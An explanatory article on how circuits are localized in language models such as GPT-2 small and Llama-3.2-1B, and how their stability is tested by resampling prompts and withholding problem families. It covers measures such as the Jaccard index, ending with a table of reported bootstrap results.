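# Stability of circuit localization in language models when prompts are resampled or problem families withheld

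## What a circuit is and how one is localized

Circuit localization is a family of methods for finding which parts of a language model produce a particular behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right name. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that explains a neural network's behaviour through the computations inside it. The researcher picks a task, runs the model on a sample of prompts for that task, alters internal parts, and keeps those that affect the output. A circuit is the resulting small set of parts, or of connections between them, that the researcher considers responsible for the behaviour.

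In a well-known example, *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) identified 26 parts of GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, as the circuit the model uses to work out who receives something in a sentence. The list came from one sample of prompts, so anyone who wants to rely on it needs to know whether another sample would have produced the same list.

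Wang and colleagues worked largely by hand, tracing effects back from the output. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) used the same approach to map a circuit for comparing years in the same model. Automated searches soon followed. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced ACDC, and *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) introduced edge attribution patching (EAP), which is much faster. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) set up a common benchmark for comparing these methods.

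### The model as a graph

GPT-2 and most later language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each one, called the residual stream. Two kinds of component take the residual stream as input and add their output back to it. Attention heads move information from earlier tokens to the current one, and MLP blocks, which are small feed-forward networks, transform the vector at a single token. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP block.

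Components only add to the stream, so its content at any layer is the sum of the token embeddings (the vectors that represent the input tokens) and the outputs of earlier components. A later component therefore receives each earlier component's output as a separate term in its input. An edge is the link from one writer to one later reader. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small. This figure follows from the architecture if each MLP block and the final output count as one reader, and each head counts as three because it uses the stream separately to form its query, key and value (the vectors that determine where it attends and what it copies).

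A circuit is a subgraph of the model's computational graph that connects the input to the output. Researchers choose how fine the graph should be. Wang and colleagues treated a head at each token position as its own node and left the MLP blocks out of their search. Others work with edges or single neurons. The choice matters when comparing two circuits, because the overlap between a list of heads and a list of edges can't be measured directly. The MIB benchmark handles this by counting a selected component as all of its outgoing edges.

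### Clean and corrupted prompts

Wang and colleagues studied a task called indirect object identification (IOI). A clean prompt reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the right continuation is "Mary". They measured the behaviour by subtracting the logit of "John" from the logit of "Mary", where a logit is the raw score the model assigns to a possible next token. Across 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small had a mean logit difference of 3.56. A difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

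To find out which parts of the model carry the relevant information, the researcher needs a matching prompt that lacks it. Hanna and colleagues replace the second "John" with a third name, so that the corrupted prompt ends "Sally gave a drink to". Nothing in this sentence favours Mary over John, and the model gives the two names roughly equal probability. The grammar, length and topic stay the same, so anything that changes inside the model between the two prompts may be part of the mechanism that chooses the name.

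Information can also be removed by ablation. Zero ablation sets a component's output to zero, which Wang and colleagues found noisy, perhaps because later components depend on the output's average value. They instead replaced the output with its average over prompts with three unrelated names. The kind of corrupted prompt also matters. Conmy and colleagues found that the methods they compared were very sensitive to it, and Mueller and colleagues remark that swapping in a random name changes the task from naming the indirect object to choosing it over a random name. In *Beyond Patching*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) object to using prompt pairs at all, because they think the design of the pair shapes the circuit unnoticed. They propose ranking components by the gradients that paraphrases of a prompt have in common, which requires no corrupted prompt, but they acknowledge that patching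 between paired prompts remains the dominant approach.

### From prompts to a circuit in four steps

A localization run scores each edge on each prompt, averages the scores over the prompts, selects edges, and evaluates the circuit that results.

The direct way to score an edge is activation patching. The researcher runs the corrupted prompt and stores every component's output, then runs the clean prompt and, at one edge only, hands the reader the stored value in place of the current one. The rest of the model computes onwards as usual. Writing M for the measure of behaviour, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, define the score as the patched run minus the clean run:

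score(e) = M(clean prompt with edge e patched) − M(clean prompt)

Suppose that the clean logit difference is 3.5 and that patching one edge lowers it to 2.9. The edge scores −0.6, so it was helping the right answer. Some scores are positive. Wang and colleagues found heads in the last layers that write against the correct name, and patching those raised the logit difference. (Signs vary between papers. Hanna and colleagues score the change in a loss, which they set to −M, and a helpful edge then comes out positive.)

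Patching needs a separate run for every edge. With 1,000 prompt pairs that is more than 32 million runs of GPT-2 small, and bigger models have more edges. EAP estimates all the scores at once from a gradient, the rate at which M changes when a reader's input changes slightly:

EAP(e) = (writer's corrupted output − writer's clean output) · (gradient of M with respect to the reader's input, on the clean prompt)

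The dot means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and summing the results. The activation difference measures how far patching would move the reader's input, and the gradient measures how strongly M responds to a small move in each direction. Computing these quantities for the whole graph takes one run on each prompt and one backward pass.

The estimate is inexact because M does not respond linearly. On a small model that completes Python docstrings, Syed and colleagues found only a weak relation between EAP scores and true patching scores (R² = 0.27), and EAP overstated effects roughly twofold. EAP still recovered the hand-found circuits better than ACDC on two of their three tasks. A crude estimate of each effect can apparently be good enough for ranking edges, though Syed and colleagues concede that the hand-found circuits are an imperfect reference.

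A worse failure occurs where the gradient on the clean prompt is close to zero although a full swap would change the output a good deal. EAP then misses the edge. EAP-IG, the variant that Hanna and colleagues introduced (IG stands for integrated gradients), keeps the activation difference and replaces the single gradient with an average over K points between the two prompts:

EAP-IG(e) = (writer's corrupted output − writer's clean output) · (1/K) × sum, for k = 1 to K, of the gradient of M at [corrupted + (k/K)(clean − corrupted)]

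The expression in square brackets is a blend of the two prompts' token embeddings, since the sentences themselves cannot be blended. Five points were enough in practice. On six tasks in GPT-2 small, the circuits from EAP-IG reproduced the model's behaviour at least as well as those from EAP. This is because EAP-IG agreed better with true patching about the few dozen most important edges, which decide whether a circuit works. It did not consistently come closer to the true score of each edge.

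Every score so far belongs to one prompt pair. To make a claim about the task, researchers usually average the scores over the discovery prompts, the ones they use to search for the circuit. Méloux and colleagues point out that this makes localization a statistical estimation problem, because the target is an edge's average effect over all the prompts the task could contain and the researcher has only a sample. Averaging also hides disagreement between prompts. An edge that scores +0.5 on half of them and −0.5 on the rest averages zero, just like an edge that does nothing. In *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report that one team saw some EAP-IG scores change sign between samples of the same task.

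The simplest way to select edges from the averaged scores is to rank them by absolute value, which also keeps edges that work against the answer, and take the top n. Hanna and colleagues got more faithful circuits from a greedy search over the scored edges. They then discard any component left without an incoming or an outgoing edge, because a head whose inputs are all corrupted contributes nothing. In one of their tasks, EAP underrated the edge from the token embeddings to the first MLP block, which is essential there, and many of the heads it selected had no selected input. Pruning then removed every edge from circuits of 100 and 200 edges.

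ACDC scores and selects in one pass. It starts from the full graph and works from the output back towards the input, trying out the removal of each incoming edge in turn, with "removal" meaning that the edge carries its corrupted value from then on. The measure is usually the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the predictions of the full model and those of the reduced graph, averaged over the discovery prompts. KL divergence is zero when two probability distributions agree and grows as they part. ACDC removes edge e for good if

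KL(full model ‖ graph without e) − KL(full model ‖ graph with e) < τ

where the researcher sets the threshold τ. A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit. On the year-comparison task, ACDC kept 68 of the roughly 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small, and earlier manual work had already found all 68. Unlike EAP, ACDC tests each edge in a graph from which others have already gone, so the order of the tests can matter, and in one of their experiments Conmy and colleagues saw that it did. With either method a continuous quantity becomes a yes or a no, and two edges with almost the same effect can land on opposite sides of the cutoff.

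The last step checks whether the selected edges suffice. The researcher runs the clean prompt with the circuit's edges intact and every other edge carrying its corrupted value. Faithfulness, in the normalized form that Hanna and colleagues use, is the share of the change from corrupted to clean behaviour that the circuit reproduces:

faithfulness = (M(circuit) − M(corrupted)) / (M(clean) − M(corrupted))

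If the full model has a logit difference of 3.5 on clean prompts and 0 on corrupted ones, a circuit that reaches 2.8 has a faithfulness of 0.8. Faithfulness can exceed 1 if the circuit leaves out edges that lower the logit difference. Hanna and colleagues aimed for at least 0.85 with 1 to 2 percent of the edges, but this is not always achievable. On IOI, with the logit difference as the measure, their EAP and EAP-IG circuits levelled off at about 0.6, while circuits from true patching scores passed 0.8. Faithfulness also depends on how the rest of the model is ablated, so scores from different papers may not be comparable.

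### The standard tasks and the MIB benchmark

Three tasks recur in studies of stability. All are simple enough for GPT-2 small, and hand-found circuits exist for IOI and Greater-Than.

| Task | Clean prompt | Right continuation | Change in the corrupted prompt | Measure of behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification (IOI) | When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to | Mary | A third name replaces the second "John" | Logit of "Mary" minus logit of "John" |
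| Greater-Than | The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17 | Any number from 33 to 99 | The start year ends in 01 | Probability of later years minus probability of the others |
| Subject-verb agreement (SVA) | The keys on the cabinet | are | "key" replaces "keys" | Probability of verbs that agree minus probability of verbs that do not |

Different studies use different prompts for the same task. For IOI, Wang and colleagues filled 15 templates (fixed sentence patterns) with random names, places and objects. For SVA, Hanna and colleagues drew 2,000 sentences of varied structure from data assembled to test grammatical knowledge in *Refining Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models* (Newman, Ang and colleagues, 2021). Méloux and colleagues instead generated simple pairs of singular and plural nouns, and measured the behaviour in logits. Two results for SVA may therefore come from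 quite different samples of English.

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) removes some of this freedom. Its circuit track has four tasks: IOI, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions. Each prompt has fixed corrupted counterparts, and the prompts for finding a circuit are separate from those for testing it. The private test set for IOI uses names and objects that the public sets lack. MIB computes faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1 percent of the edges to all of them, and derives two scores from the resulting curve. One is the area under the curve, which is larger when the circuits perform the task well. The other is the area between the curve and 1, which is smaller when the circuits behave like the full model, including its mistakes.

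EAP-IG came out best on average, not the true edge patching that it approximates. On IOI, edge patching's distance from the full model (0 is perfect) was 0.02 in GPT-2 small but 0.49 in the 0.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen-2.5, where EAP-IG's was 0.03. Mueller and colleagues suspect that they ran edge patching on too few prompts because it is so slow, and add that the effects of single edges may not predict the effect of removing many at once. In the contest that Arad and colleagues organized on the benchmark later that year, several entries matched or beat these results by combining methods or by filtering out edges with unstable scores. The MIB scores measure how well a method's circuits reproduce behaviour, so a method could rank first and still return different edges from another draw of the training prompts.

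### Two questions to ask of a circuit

Researchers commonly refer to "the IOI circuit". Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) note in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that this phrase assumes a single stable circuit for each model and task, and that recent work increasingly challenges this assumption. The assumption can fail in two ways, which require separate tests.

One test is whether the search returns the same parts on new prompts of the same kind. The task, templates and method stay fixed, while the names, numbers or nouns in the prompts change. This tests the structure of the circuit, and Méloux and colleagues report that the selected edges can differ considerably from one draw of prompts to the next.

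A problem family is a group of prompts for one task that share a template, a format or a type of problem. For Greater-Than, for example, Hanna and colleagues use prompts about wars and years, a price range ("The ring's price ranges from $1741 to $17") and a bare list of rising numbers. To test whether a circuit still accounts for the behaviour on a kind of problem it was not found on, the researcher leaves one family out of the search and then measures the circuit's faithfulness on that family.

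A search can give stable results on resampled prompts without finding a circuit that works on withheld problem families, and the reverse can also happen. A search on a single narrow template might return the same edges every time, but the circuit might fail on the next family. Another search might return different edges on every draw, even though each set works on all the families.

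## Designing the test: resampling, withholding and measuring agreement

To test a circuit, a researcher changes the prompts in a controlled way, reruns the search or the circuit, and compares the outcome with the original. The result depends on what the researcher changes, how they draw the new prompts, and how they measure agreement.

An invented example helps to make these choices concrete. Suppose that a language model can add two-digit numbers and a researcher wants to know which edges it uses. There are five problem families with 200 prompts each:

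- bare equations ("47 + 38 =")
- word problems ("Ana has 47 stamps and buys 38 more. Her total is")
- spelled-out numbers ("Forty-seven plus thirty-eight, in digits, is")
- tables with 47 and 38 in a column above an empty total
- dialogue in which one person asks another for the sum

The same 200 pairs of numbers appear in every family, so a difference between families can't come from the numbers. Each prompt has a corrupted partner with a different second number. For example, 47 + 38 becomes 47 + 31, which changes the right answer from 85 to 78. The measure of behaviour is the logit of the clean answer minus the logit of the corrupted answer. The model's graph has 10,000 edges, and a circuit is the 100 edges with the largest absolute scores. All results for this example are invented too.

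### What to vary

The changes in this table run from the narrowest to the widest.

| What changes | In the addition example | Claim under test |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts within a template | "62 + 19 =" replaces "47 + 38 =" | The circuit does not depend on the luck of the draw |
| Fillers | Coins replace stamps in the word problems | The circuit is not specific to certain names, nouns or numbers |
| Corrupted partners | The first number changes instead of the second | The circuit is not specific to one contrast |
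| Templates | "The sum 47 + 38 equals" replaces "47 + 38 =" | The circuit is not specific to one wording |
| Problem families | Word problems replace equations | The circuit accounts for addition in whatever form it comes |

A claim about a circuit should cover only the kinds of prompt variation under which the circuit has stayed stable. If a researcher resamples only the numbers in "47 + 38 =", a stable result supports a claim about that template, but not yet about addition in general.

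Changing the corrupted prompt also changes what patching can find, because patching only detects parts whose output differs between the clean and corrupted prompts. If the prompts differ only in the second number, a head that copies the first number has the same output in both runs and scores zero, even if the model's answer depends on it. Two circuits can therefore differ even though the model's computation on the clean prompts was the same. Méloux and colleagues varied the corrupted prompt by adding random noise to the token embeddings at nine strengths, and they regard a change of strength as a change in the experimental question.

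The distinction between a template and a problem family isn't always obvious. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) lists 14 templates for IOI, made from seven wordings with the two names in either order, and 30 for SVA, in 15 pairs that differ in whether the correct verb is singular or plural. A researcher might treat the order of the names as a detail of wording or as a separate type of problem. The researcher should decide before seeing any circuits, because a grouping made afterwards can be influenced by the differences it is supposed to test.

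### Drawing the prompts again

Resampling schemes differ in how many prompts two draws share. All of them keep each clean prompt with its corrupted partner.

In a bootstrap, the researcher draws 200 prompts at random from the 200 equations, putting each one back before drawing the next, so some prompts come up several times and others never do. A given prompt has a (1 − 1/200)^200, or about 37 percent, chance of never being drawn, so a bootstrap sample contains about 63 percent of the distinct prompts. Two bootstrap samples share about 0.63 × 0.63, or 40 percent, of the original prompts. Méloux and colleagues drew 100 bootstrap samples and repeated the whole search on each.

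Subsampling means drawing a smaller set from a large pool without repeats. Wu and colleagues drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000 for each task. Because each set is about a tenth of the pool, two sets drawn independently share about a tenth of their prompts. A researcher can also split the prompts into two disjoint halves and search each half separately, so that the two searches share no prompts.

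| Scheme | Prompts in each draw | Prompts that two draws share |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap from 200 | 200, about 126 of them distinct | About 80 |
| Subsamples from 10,000 | 1,000 | About 100 |
| Disjoint halves of 200 | 100 | None |
| Fresh sets from a prompt generator | 200 | Few or none |

Two bootstrap samples of 200 prompts differ in an edge's average score by about as much as two fresh sets of 200 do. The bootstrap samples share many prompts, but they also repeat some, and a prompt drawn three times counts three times, which offsets the overlap. If an edge's score varies from prompt to prompt with standard deviation σ, the typical difference is about 0.10σ in both cases. Between disjoint halves it is 0.14σ, because each average uses only 100 prompts. Disjoint halves are the cleanest test of whether a circuit holds on entirely new prompts, but they understate the stability of a circuit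 found on all 200.

The bootstrap can only resample the prompts already in the dataset. If none of the 200 equations contains a number ending in zero, no bootstrap sample will contain one either, and an edge that matters only for such numbers will never show up. Fresh sets of prompts avoid this problem when a generator can easily produce them, and Méloux and colleagues also ran the test this way. For exam questions or other data that somebody had to collect, the bootstrap and disjoint halves are often the only options.

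Bootstrapping EAP or EAP-IG takes very little extra computation, because the researcher can store each edge's score on each prompt once (10 million scores for the 1,000 addition prompts) and then average the scores over each resampled set of prompts. ACDC removes edges in sequence, so it has to be rerun in full on every sample.

When a sample spans several families, the researcher should draw from each family separately. If all 1,000 addition prompts were bootstrapped together, the number of equations would vary by about 13 either way around 200, and the changing mix would cause some of the difference between circuits. It's also worth running the search twice on identical prompts to check for variation that the prompts don't cause. EAP should return the same circuit both times, but a method that learns which edges to keep by training may not.

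### Leaving one family out

Resampling all five families shows how much a circuit depends on the sample, but every sample contains every family. Leaving one family out of the search takes four steps, shown here with dialogue as the withheld family:

1. Split the 200 number pairs into 100 for the search, 50 for choosing the circuit's size, and 50 for the final test.
2. Score and rank the edges on the 400 search prompts from the other four families.
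3. Choose the size on the 200 prompts set aside for that purpose, again from those four families, and fix the circuit.
4. Measure the circuit's faithfulness once on the 50 dialogue test prompts and, for comparison, on the 200 test prompts from the other four families.

The researcher then repeats the procedure with each of the other families withheld. This yields five results, which are best reported separately because a good average can hide one family on which the circuit fails. The five searches aren't independent, since any two share three families.

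Suppose the rule is to choose the smallest circuit with a faithfulness of at least 0.85, and the scores are as follows.

| Edges in the circuit | Faithfulness on the four families, prompts for choosing the size | Faithfulness on dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| 200 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| 400 | 0.95 | 0.86 |

Based on the four families, the researcher chooses 100 edges and reports 0.70 for dialogue. If the researcher had looked at the dialogue column first, the same rule would have led to 400 edges and a score of 0.86. Dialogue would then have helped to select the circuit, and the result would no longer show how a circuit chosen without dialogue performs on it. The same problem arises if the researcher adjusts the score threshold, the type of corrupted prompt, the search method or anything else after seeing the withheld family.

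In *Circuit Condensation*, Senthil Kumar (2026) retrains models so that their circuits shrink. Each task has separate sets of 2,000 prompts for the search and retraining, 2,000 for choosing a circuit, and 1,000 held out until the choice is final. A circuit qualifies if its accuracy on the second set is within 0.05 of the full graph's. Of 96 circuits chosen this way, 91 still met the tolerance on the held-out prompts, and the other five missed it by a median of 0.009. The held-out prompts come from the same tasks and formats as the rest, so this result doesn't show how the circuits would perform on a withheld family.

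The dialogue score of 0.70 also needs some context. Suppose that the full model's measure of behaviour is 3.0 on clean dialogue prompts and −3.0 on corrupted ones, and that the circuit reaches 1.2. Its faithfulness is (1.2 + 3.0) / (3.0 + 3.0) = 0.70. A circuit with no preference between the two answers would reach 0 and have a faithfulness of 0.5, which sounds better than it is. (This happens because the corrupted prompt reverses the answer. Where it merely removes the information, as in IOI with a third name, no preference means a faithfulness of about 0.)

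A useful comparison is a 100-edge circuit found on dialogue itself and tested on the same 50 prompts. If that circuit scores 0.95, the original circuit has missed something that dialogue requires. If it scores only 0.72, 100 edges are too few for dialogue whichever problems they were found on, and poor transfer is not the main problem. The full model must also be able to solve the withheld problems, because otherwise the clean and corrupted scores are close and the ratio means little.

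The withheld family has to differ from the families used to find the circuit. If word problems and dialogue both contain short stories about stamps, for example, the researcher should withhold both together. The test still covers only five families, however many prompts each one contains.

### Measuring the overlap of two circuits

The usual measure of structural agreement is the Jaccard index, the number of edges that two circuits share divided by the number found in either:

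J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Take two bootstrap samples of the bare equations, and suppose that the resulting circuits A and B have 80 of their 100 edges in common. Then 100 + 100 − 80 = 120 edges occur in at least one of them, and J = 80/120 = 0.67. Each circuit shares 80 percent of its edges with the other, so the Jaccard index makes the agreement look lower than most readers would expect. For circuits of equal size the conversion is

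shared fraction = 2J / (1 + J)

Méloux and colleagues found an average Jaccard index of 0.56 under the bootstrap, which corresponds to about 72 percent shared edges. They tentatively suggest a minimum of 0.80, or about 89 percent shared edges, for calling a circuit stable.

Now suppose that a circuit C, found on word problems, shares 40 edges with A, giving a Jaccard index of 40/160 = 0.25. Because the circuits from two samples of equations have an index of 0.67, this lower figure suggests that the two families use different edges. If the index between the equation samples had also been 0.25, sampling noise alone could explain the difference between equations and word problems. Every comparison between families therefore needs a comparison within each family, with the same number of prompts and the same circuit size.

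With more than two circuits, researchers average J over all pairs. Wu and colleagues' four sets give six pairs, and 100 bootstrap samples give 4,950. Those 4,950 pairs are not independent, because each circuit appears in 99 of them. Dividing the standard deviation of J across them by the square root of 4,950 would therefore make the average look far more precise than it is.

The Jaccard index can be low for circuits of unequal size even when they are compatible, because J can't exceed the smaller size divided by the larger. If a circuit of 50 edges lies entirely inside one of 100, then J = 50/100 = 0.5. Two circuits of 100 edges with the same J share about 67 edges, and each has about 33 that the other lacks. Selecting edges by a threshold on their scores, rather than taking a fixed number, gives circuits whose size varies from sample to sample. In their comparison of search settings on IOI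 in an instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.2 1B, Méloux and colleagues obtained circuits of between 3 and 12 edges. For a circuit of 3 edges and one of 12, J can't exceed 0.25 even if the first is part of the second.

Containment, the number of shared edges divided by the number of edges in the smaller circuit, is 1 when one circuit is nested inside the other. But a large enough circuit contains almost any other, and the full graph contains every circuit. The simplest remedy is to cut both circuits to the same number of edges and report J at several sizes, as Wu and colleagues do. Where that isn't possible, reporting both J and containment shows whether the circuits conflict or only differ in size.

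The Jaccard index is also hard to interpret for very small circuits. Two 3-edge circuits can only have an index of 0, 0.2, 0.5 or 1, and replacing a single edge lowers it from 1 to 0.5. In 100-edge circuits, the same replacement lowers it only to 0.98. When the values for tiny circuits fall into separate clusters, the model might have several distinct mechanisms, or one edge might fall just above the cutoff in some circuits and just below it in others.

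Neither measure reflects how much an edge matters. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own results and suggest that a weighted measure might reveal a stable core with a changing periphery. One simple version takes the smaller and the larger of each edge's two absolute scores, counting an unselected edge as zero, and divides the sum of the smaller scores by the sum of the larger ones. If the 80 edges common to A and B score 0.10 in both, and the 20 others in each circuit score 0.02, the weighted index is 8.0/8.8, or 0.91, compared with 0.67 unweighted.

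### Correcting for chance

Two circuits share some edges even if each is a random selection. When both contain k of N edges, the expected number of shared edges is k²/N, and the expected Jaccard index is about

J by chance ≈ k / (2N − k)

For the addition circuits, chance agreement is one shared edge and a J of 0.005, which is negligible. It grows as circuits take up more of the graph, and J is always 1 when they contain every edge.

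N also depends on how the researcher draws the graph. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges in Hanna and colleagues' graph but only 2,041 in Senthil Kumar's, where all the heads in a layer share one input node. For circuits of 400 edges, chance agreement is 0.006 in the larger graph and 0.11 in the smaller.

Feature selection, the branch of statistics concerned with picking a few useful variables out of many, offers ready-made corrections. The survey *Stable Feature Selection for Biomarker Discovery* (2010) lists several overlap measures for selected sets. One is the Dice-Sørensen index, which for circuits of equal size is the shared fraction above. Another is Kuncheva's index, which corrects for chance and requires sets of equal size. With r shared edges it is

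(rN − k²) / (k(N − k))

The value is 0 when the sets overlap as much as expected by chance and 1 when they are identical. For A and B it is (80 × 10,000 − 100²) / (100 × 9,900) = 790,000/990,000, or 0.80, almost the same as the uncorrected shared fraction. According to *An information theoretic approach to quantify the stability of feature selection* (2024), this index and Jaccard's appear to be the most widely accepted measures for such sets. A study can report both, as *Stabilizing Sparse Cox Model using Clinical Structures in Electronic Medical Records* (2014) does for patient data, averaging each over all pairs of top-k sets from bootstrap samples.

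Random selection is a weak baseline, however, because some edges may matter for almost any text and would then appear in every circuit, whatever the task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports Jaccard indices between 0.62 and 1.00 for circuits of different tasks in the Gemma-2 models. Those circuits were found with EAP-IG and consist of whole components instead of edges. A better baseline for the addition circuits would therefore be a circuit of the same size for an unrelated task, found in the same model by the same method.

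### Comparing scores and counting selections

Overlap measures inherit the all-or-nothing cutoff of the selection step. Rank correlation avoids it by comparing the order of all edges. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) takes this approach to addition in Gemma-2-2b, a model with over 79,000 edges, and compares subtasks that differ in how many digits the two numbers have. The measure is Spearman's coefficient:

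ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences) / (N(N² − 1))

The drawback of rank correlation is that it counts all edges alike, and in a typical graph nearly all of them lie outside the circuit. Suppose the circuit is the top 100 of 10,000 edges. If two searches rank the same 100 edges on top in the same order but rank the other 9,900 at random, the circuits are identical, yet ρ is only about 0.03. If instead the two rankings are the same except that the top 100 edges have swapped places with the next 100, the circuits share no edges, yet ρ is about 0.99999. Neither case is realistic, but they show that a high rank correlation is poor evidence that the circuits match, and that a low one may reflect only noise among unimportant edges.

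The researcher must also decide whether to rank edges by signed or absolute scores. Wu and colleagues use absolute scores, as they do when selecting edges. With absolute scores, an edge that helps the right answer in one sample and works against it in another can have the same rank in both.

Pearson correlation compares the scores themselves, so a few parts with very large effects can dominate it. *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models* (2024) uses it to compare the patching effects of attention heads across arithmetic subtasks, also in Gemma-2-2b.

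Each of these measures gives one number for a pair of circuits and doesn't show which edges are reliable. To find the reliable edges, researchers count how often each edge appears across many repeated searches. Méloux and colleagues did this for 330 Greater-Than circuits in GPT-2 small, varying the search settings as well as the prompts. Only 464 of the 32,491 edges appeared in any circuit. Of these, 94 appeared in at least 30 percent of the circuits, and a handful in more than 80 percent. The most frequent edge, from the MLP block in layer 10 to the output, appeared in 92 percent.

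Selection frequencies don't show which edges occur together. Suppose that 50 edges appear in every addition circuit and another 100 appear in half of them. These 100 might form two alternative routes of 50 edges each, with every circuit containing one complete route, or each circuit might contain a random 50 of the 100. The selection frequencies and the average number of shared edges are the same in both cases. Only the individual Jaccard values distinguish them. With two routes, every pair of circuits scores either 1 or 0.33, while with random mixtures nearly all pairs score around 0.6.

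Building a consensus circuit from the edges that appear in, say, at least 80 percent of searches is also risky. In this example, the consensus circuit would keep the 50 constant edges and drop both routes, so it might not be able to add. A consensus circuit needs its own faithfulness test because no search has returned it.

### Checks built into CircuitKIT

Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe CircuitKIT, a software library that includes a stability check and a generalization check among its six standard tests of a circuit. For stability, it repeats the search on different random samples of the same task with the same method, then reports the Jaccard index of the circuits and the Spearman correlation of their scores. For generalization, it takes a circuit found on a source task, runs it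 on a related target task without a new search, and divides one faithfulness score by the other:

transfer = faithfulness on the target task / faithfulness on the source task

For example, the library pairs IOI with a version that has two-sentence contexts. It can also test every task's circuit on every other task. This differs from leaving one family out, where the search covers all families but one. A researcher could do that with the library by pooling four families as the source task.

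If the addition circuit has a faithfulness of 0.89 on the test prompts from its four search families and 0.70 on dialogue, its transfer score is the ratio of the two, 0.79. The ratio should always be reported with both scores, because a circuit with a faithfulness of 0.3 on both tasks has a perfect transfer score of 1. The default setting divides the raw measures of behaviour instead, which can mislead. If the full model's logit difference is 4 on equations and 2 on dialogue, a circuit that reproduces both exactly gets a transfer score of 0.5. Seth and colleagues recommend using faithfulness for measures that can be negative, such as logit differences.

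By default, CircuitKIT drops prompt pairs whose clean and corrupted halves differ in token count, because EAP compares the two position by position. In one demonstration, this removed 69 of 334 pairs. In a test with several problem families, the filter might remove many word problems but no equations, so the researcher should check afterwards that the families are still equal in size.

Reporting overlap alongside faithfulness is useful because a faithful circuit can have little overlap with another circuit for the same task. On IOI in GPT-2 small, one of the library's search methods returned a circuit that scored 0.89 and 1.00 on two faithfulness tests, but none of its 15 highest-scoring components was among the 15 attention heads that Seth and colleagues took from the hand-found circuit.

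They ran EAP-IG on three samples of 256 prompts for each of two tasks in six models, and concede that three samples give limited statistical power. The average Jaccard index was at least 0.80 in every case, but it needs a correction for chance because the circuits kept about 70 percent of all components. In Llama-3.2-1B, the circuits kept 371 of 528 components, and two random selections of this size would have a Jaccard index of about 0.54. The 0.83 they report for IOI in this model corresponds to about 0.69 on Kuncheva's index, which corrects for chance overlap.

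## How much circuits change when the prompts are resampled

Méloux and colleagues ran the bootstrap test on IOI, Greater-Than and SVA in GPT-2 small, Meta's Llama-3.2-1B and the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.2-1B. For each pair of task and model, they ran the 100 searches described earlier, using EAP-IG.

They then repeated the test with newly generated datasets for the same task instead of bootstrap samples. Next they paraphrased the prompts, except for SVA, whose prompts they considered too simple to reword. Besides the Jaccard index, they report the circuit error, the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give different answers.

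### How much one edge's effect varies

A circuit's instability could come from the model, if an edge matters much more on some prompts than on others, or from the method used to estimate the edge's effect. To separate these two sources, Méloux and colleagues patched the edges of GPT-2 small one by one on IOI and Greater-Than, without gradient approximation. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often close to half its mean. For example, an edge that lowers the logit difference by 0.6 on average would typically lower it by 0.3 to 0.9 on a given prompt.

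The relative spread was larger with EAP. EAP scores tend to be smaller than the exact effects and to vary less in absolute terms, but their standard deviation often exceeds their mean. An EAP score from a single prompt is therefore a poor guide to an edge's average importance.

Méloux and colleagues describe this as a signal-to-noise ratio that is often below 1. That ratio is for single prompts. A search averages over many prompts, and the error of the average shrinks with the square root of their number. If an edge's standard deviation equals its mean, the average over 100 prompts has a standard error of 10 percent of the mean. That is accurate enough to separate a strong edge from a weak one, but two edges whose true averages differ by 5 percent will often change order from one sample to the next. If the cutoff lies between them, the circuit changes.

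### The averages and the figures behind them

The mean Jaccard index was 0.561 under the bootstrap, 0.790 for new datasets and 0.799 for paraphrases. Mean circuit error fell in the same order, from 0.440 to 0.300 to 0.150. At face value, these results suggest that circuits are more stable when prompts are reworded than when the original prompts are resampled.

The results differ greatly between tasks and models, which the averages don't show. Each cell in the table below gives the mean Jaccard index, followed by the circuit error in brackets. The edge counts come from single EAP-IG searches on the original data, so the resampled circuits may differ somewhat in size.

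| Task | Model | Edges | Bootstrap | New datasets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-Than | Llama-3.2-1B | 21 | 0.42 (0.21) | 0.74 (0.24) | 0.64 (0.22) |
| Greater-Than | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 16 | 0.33 (0.21) | 0.51 (0.18) | 0.85 (0.17) |
| IOI | GPT-2 small | 20 | 0.67 (0.11) | 0.88 (0.03) | 0.89 (0.01) |
| IOI | Llama-3.2-1B | 7 | 0.39 (0.66) | 0.86 (0.15) | 0.88 (0.16) |
| IOI | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 7 | 0.34 (0.69) | 0.76 (0.22) | 0.74 (0.18) |
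| SVA | GPT-2 small | 1 | 1.00 (0.08) | 1.00 (0.06) | not run |
| SVA | Llama-3.2-1B | 26 | 0.66 (0.80) | 0.80 (0.77) | not run |
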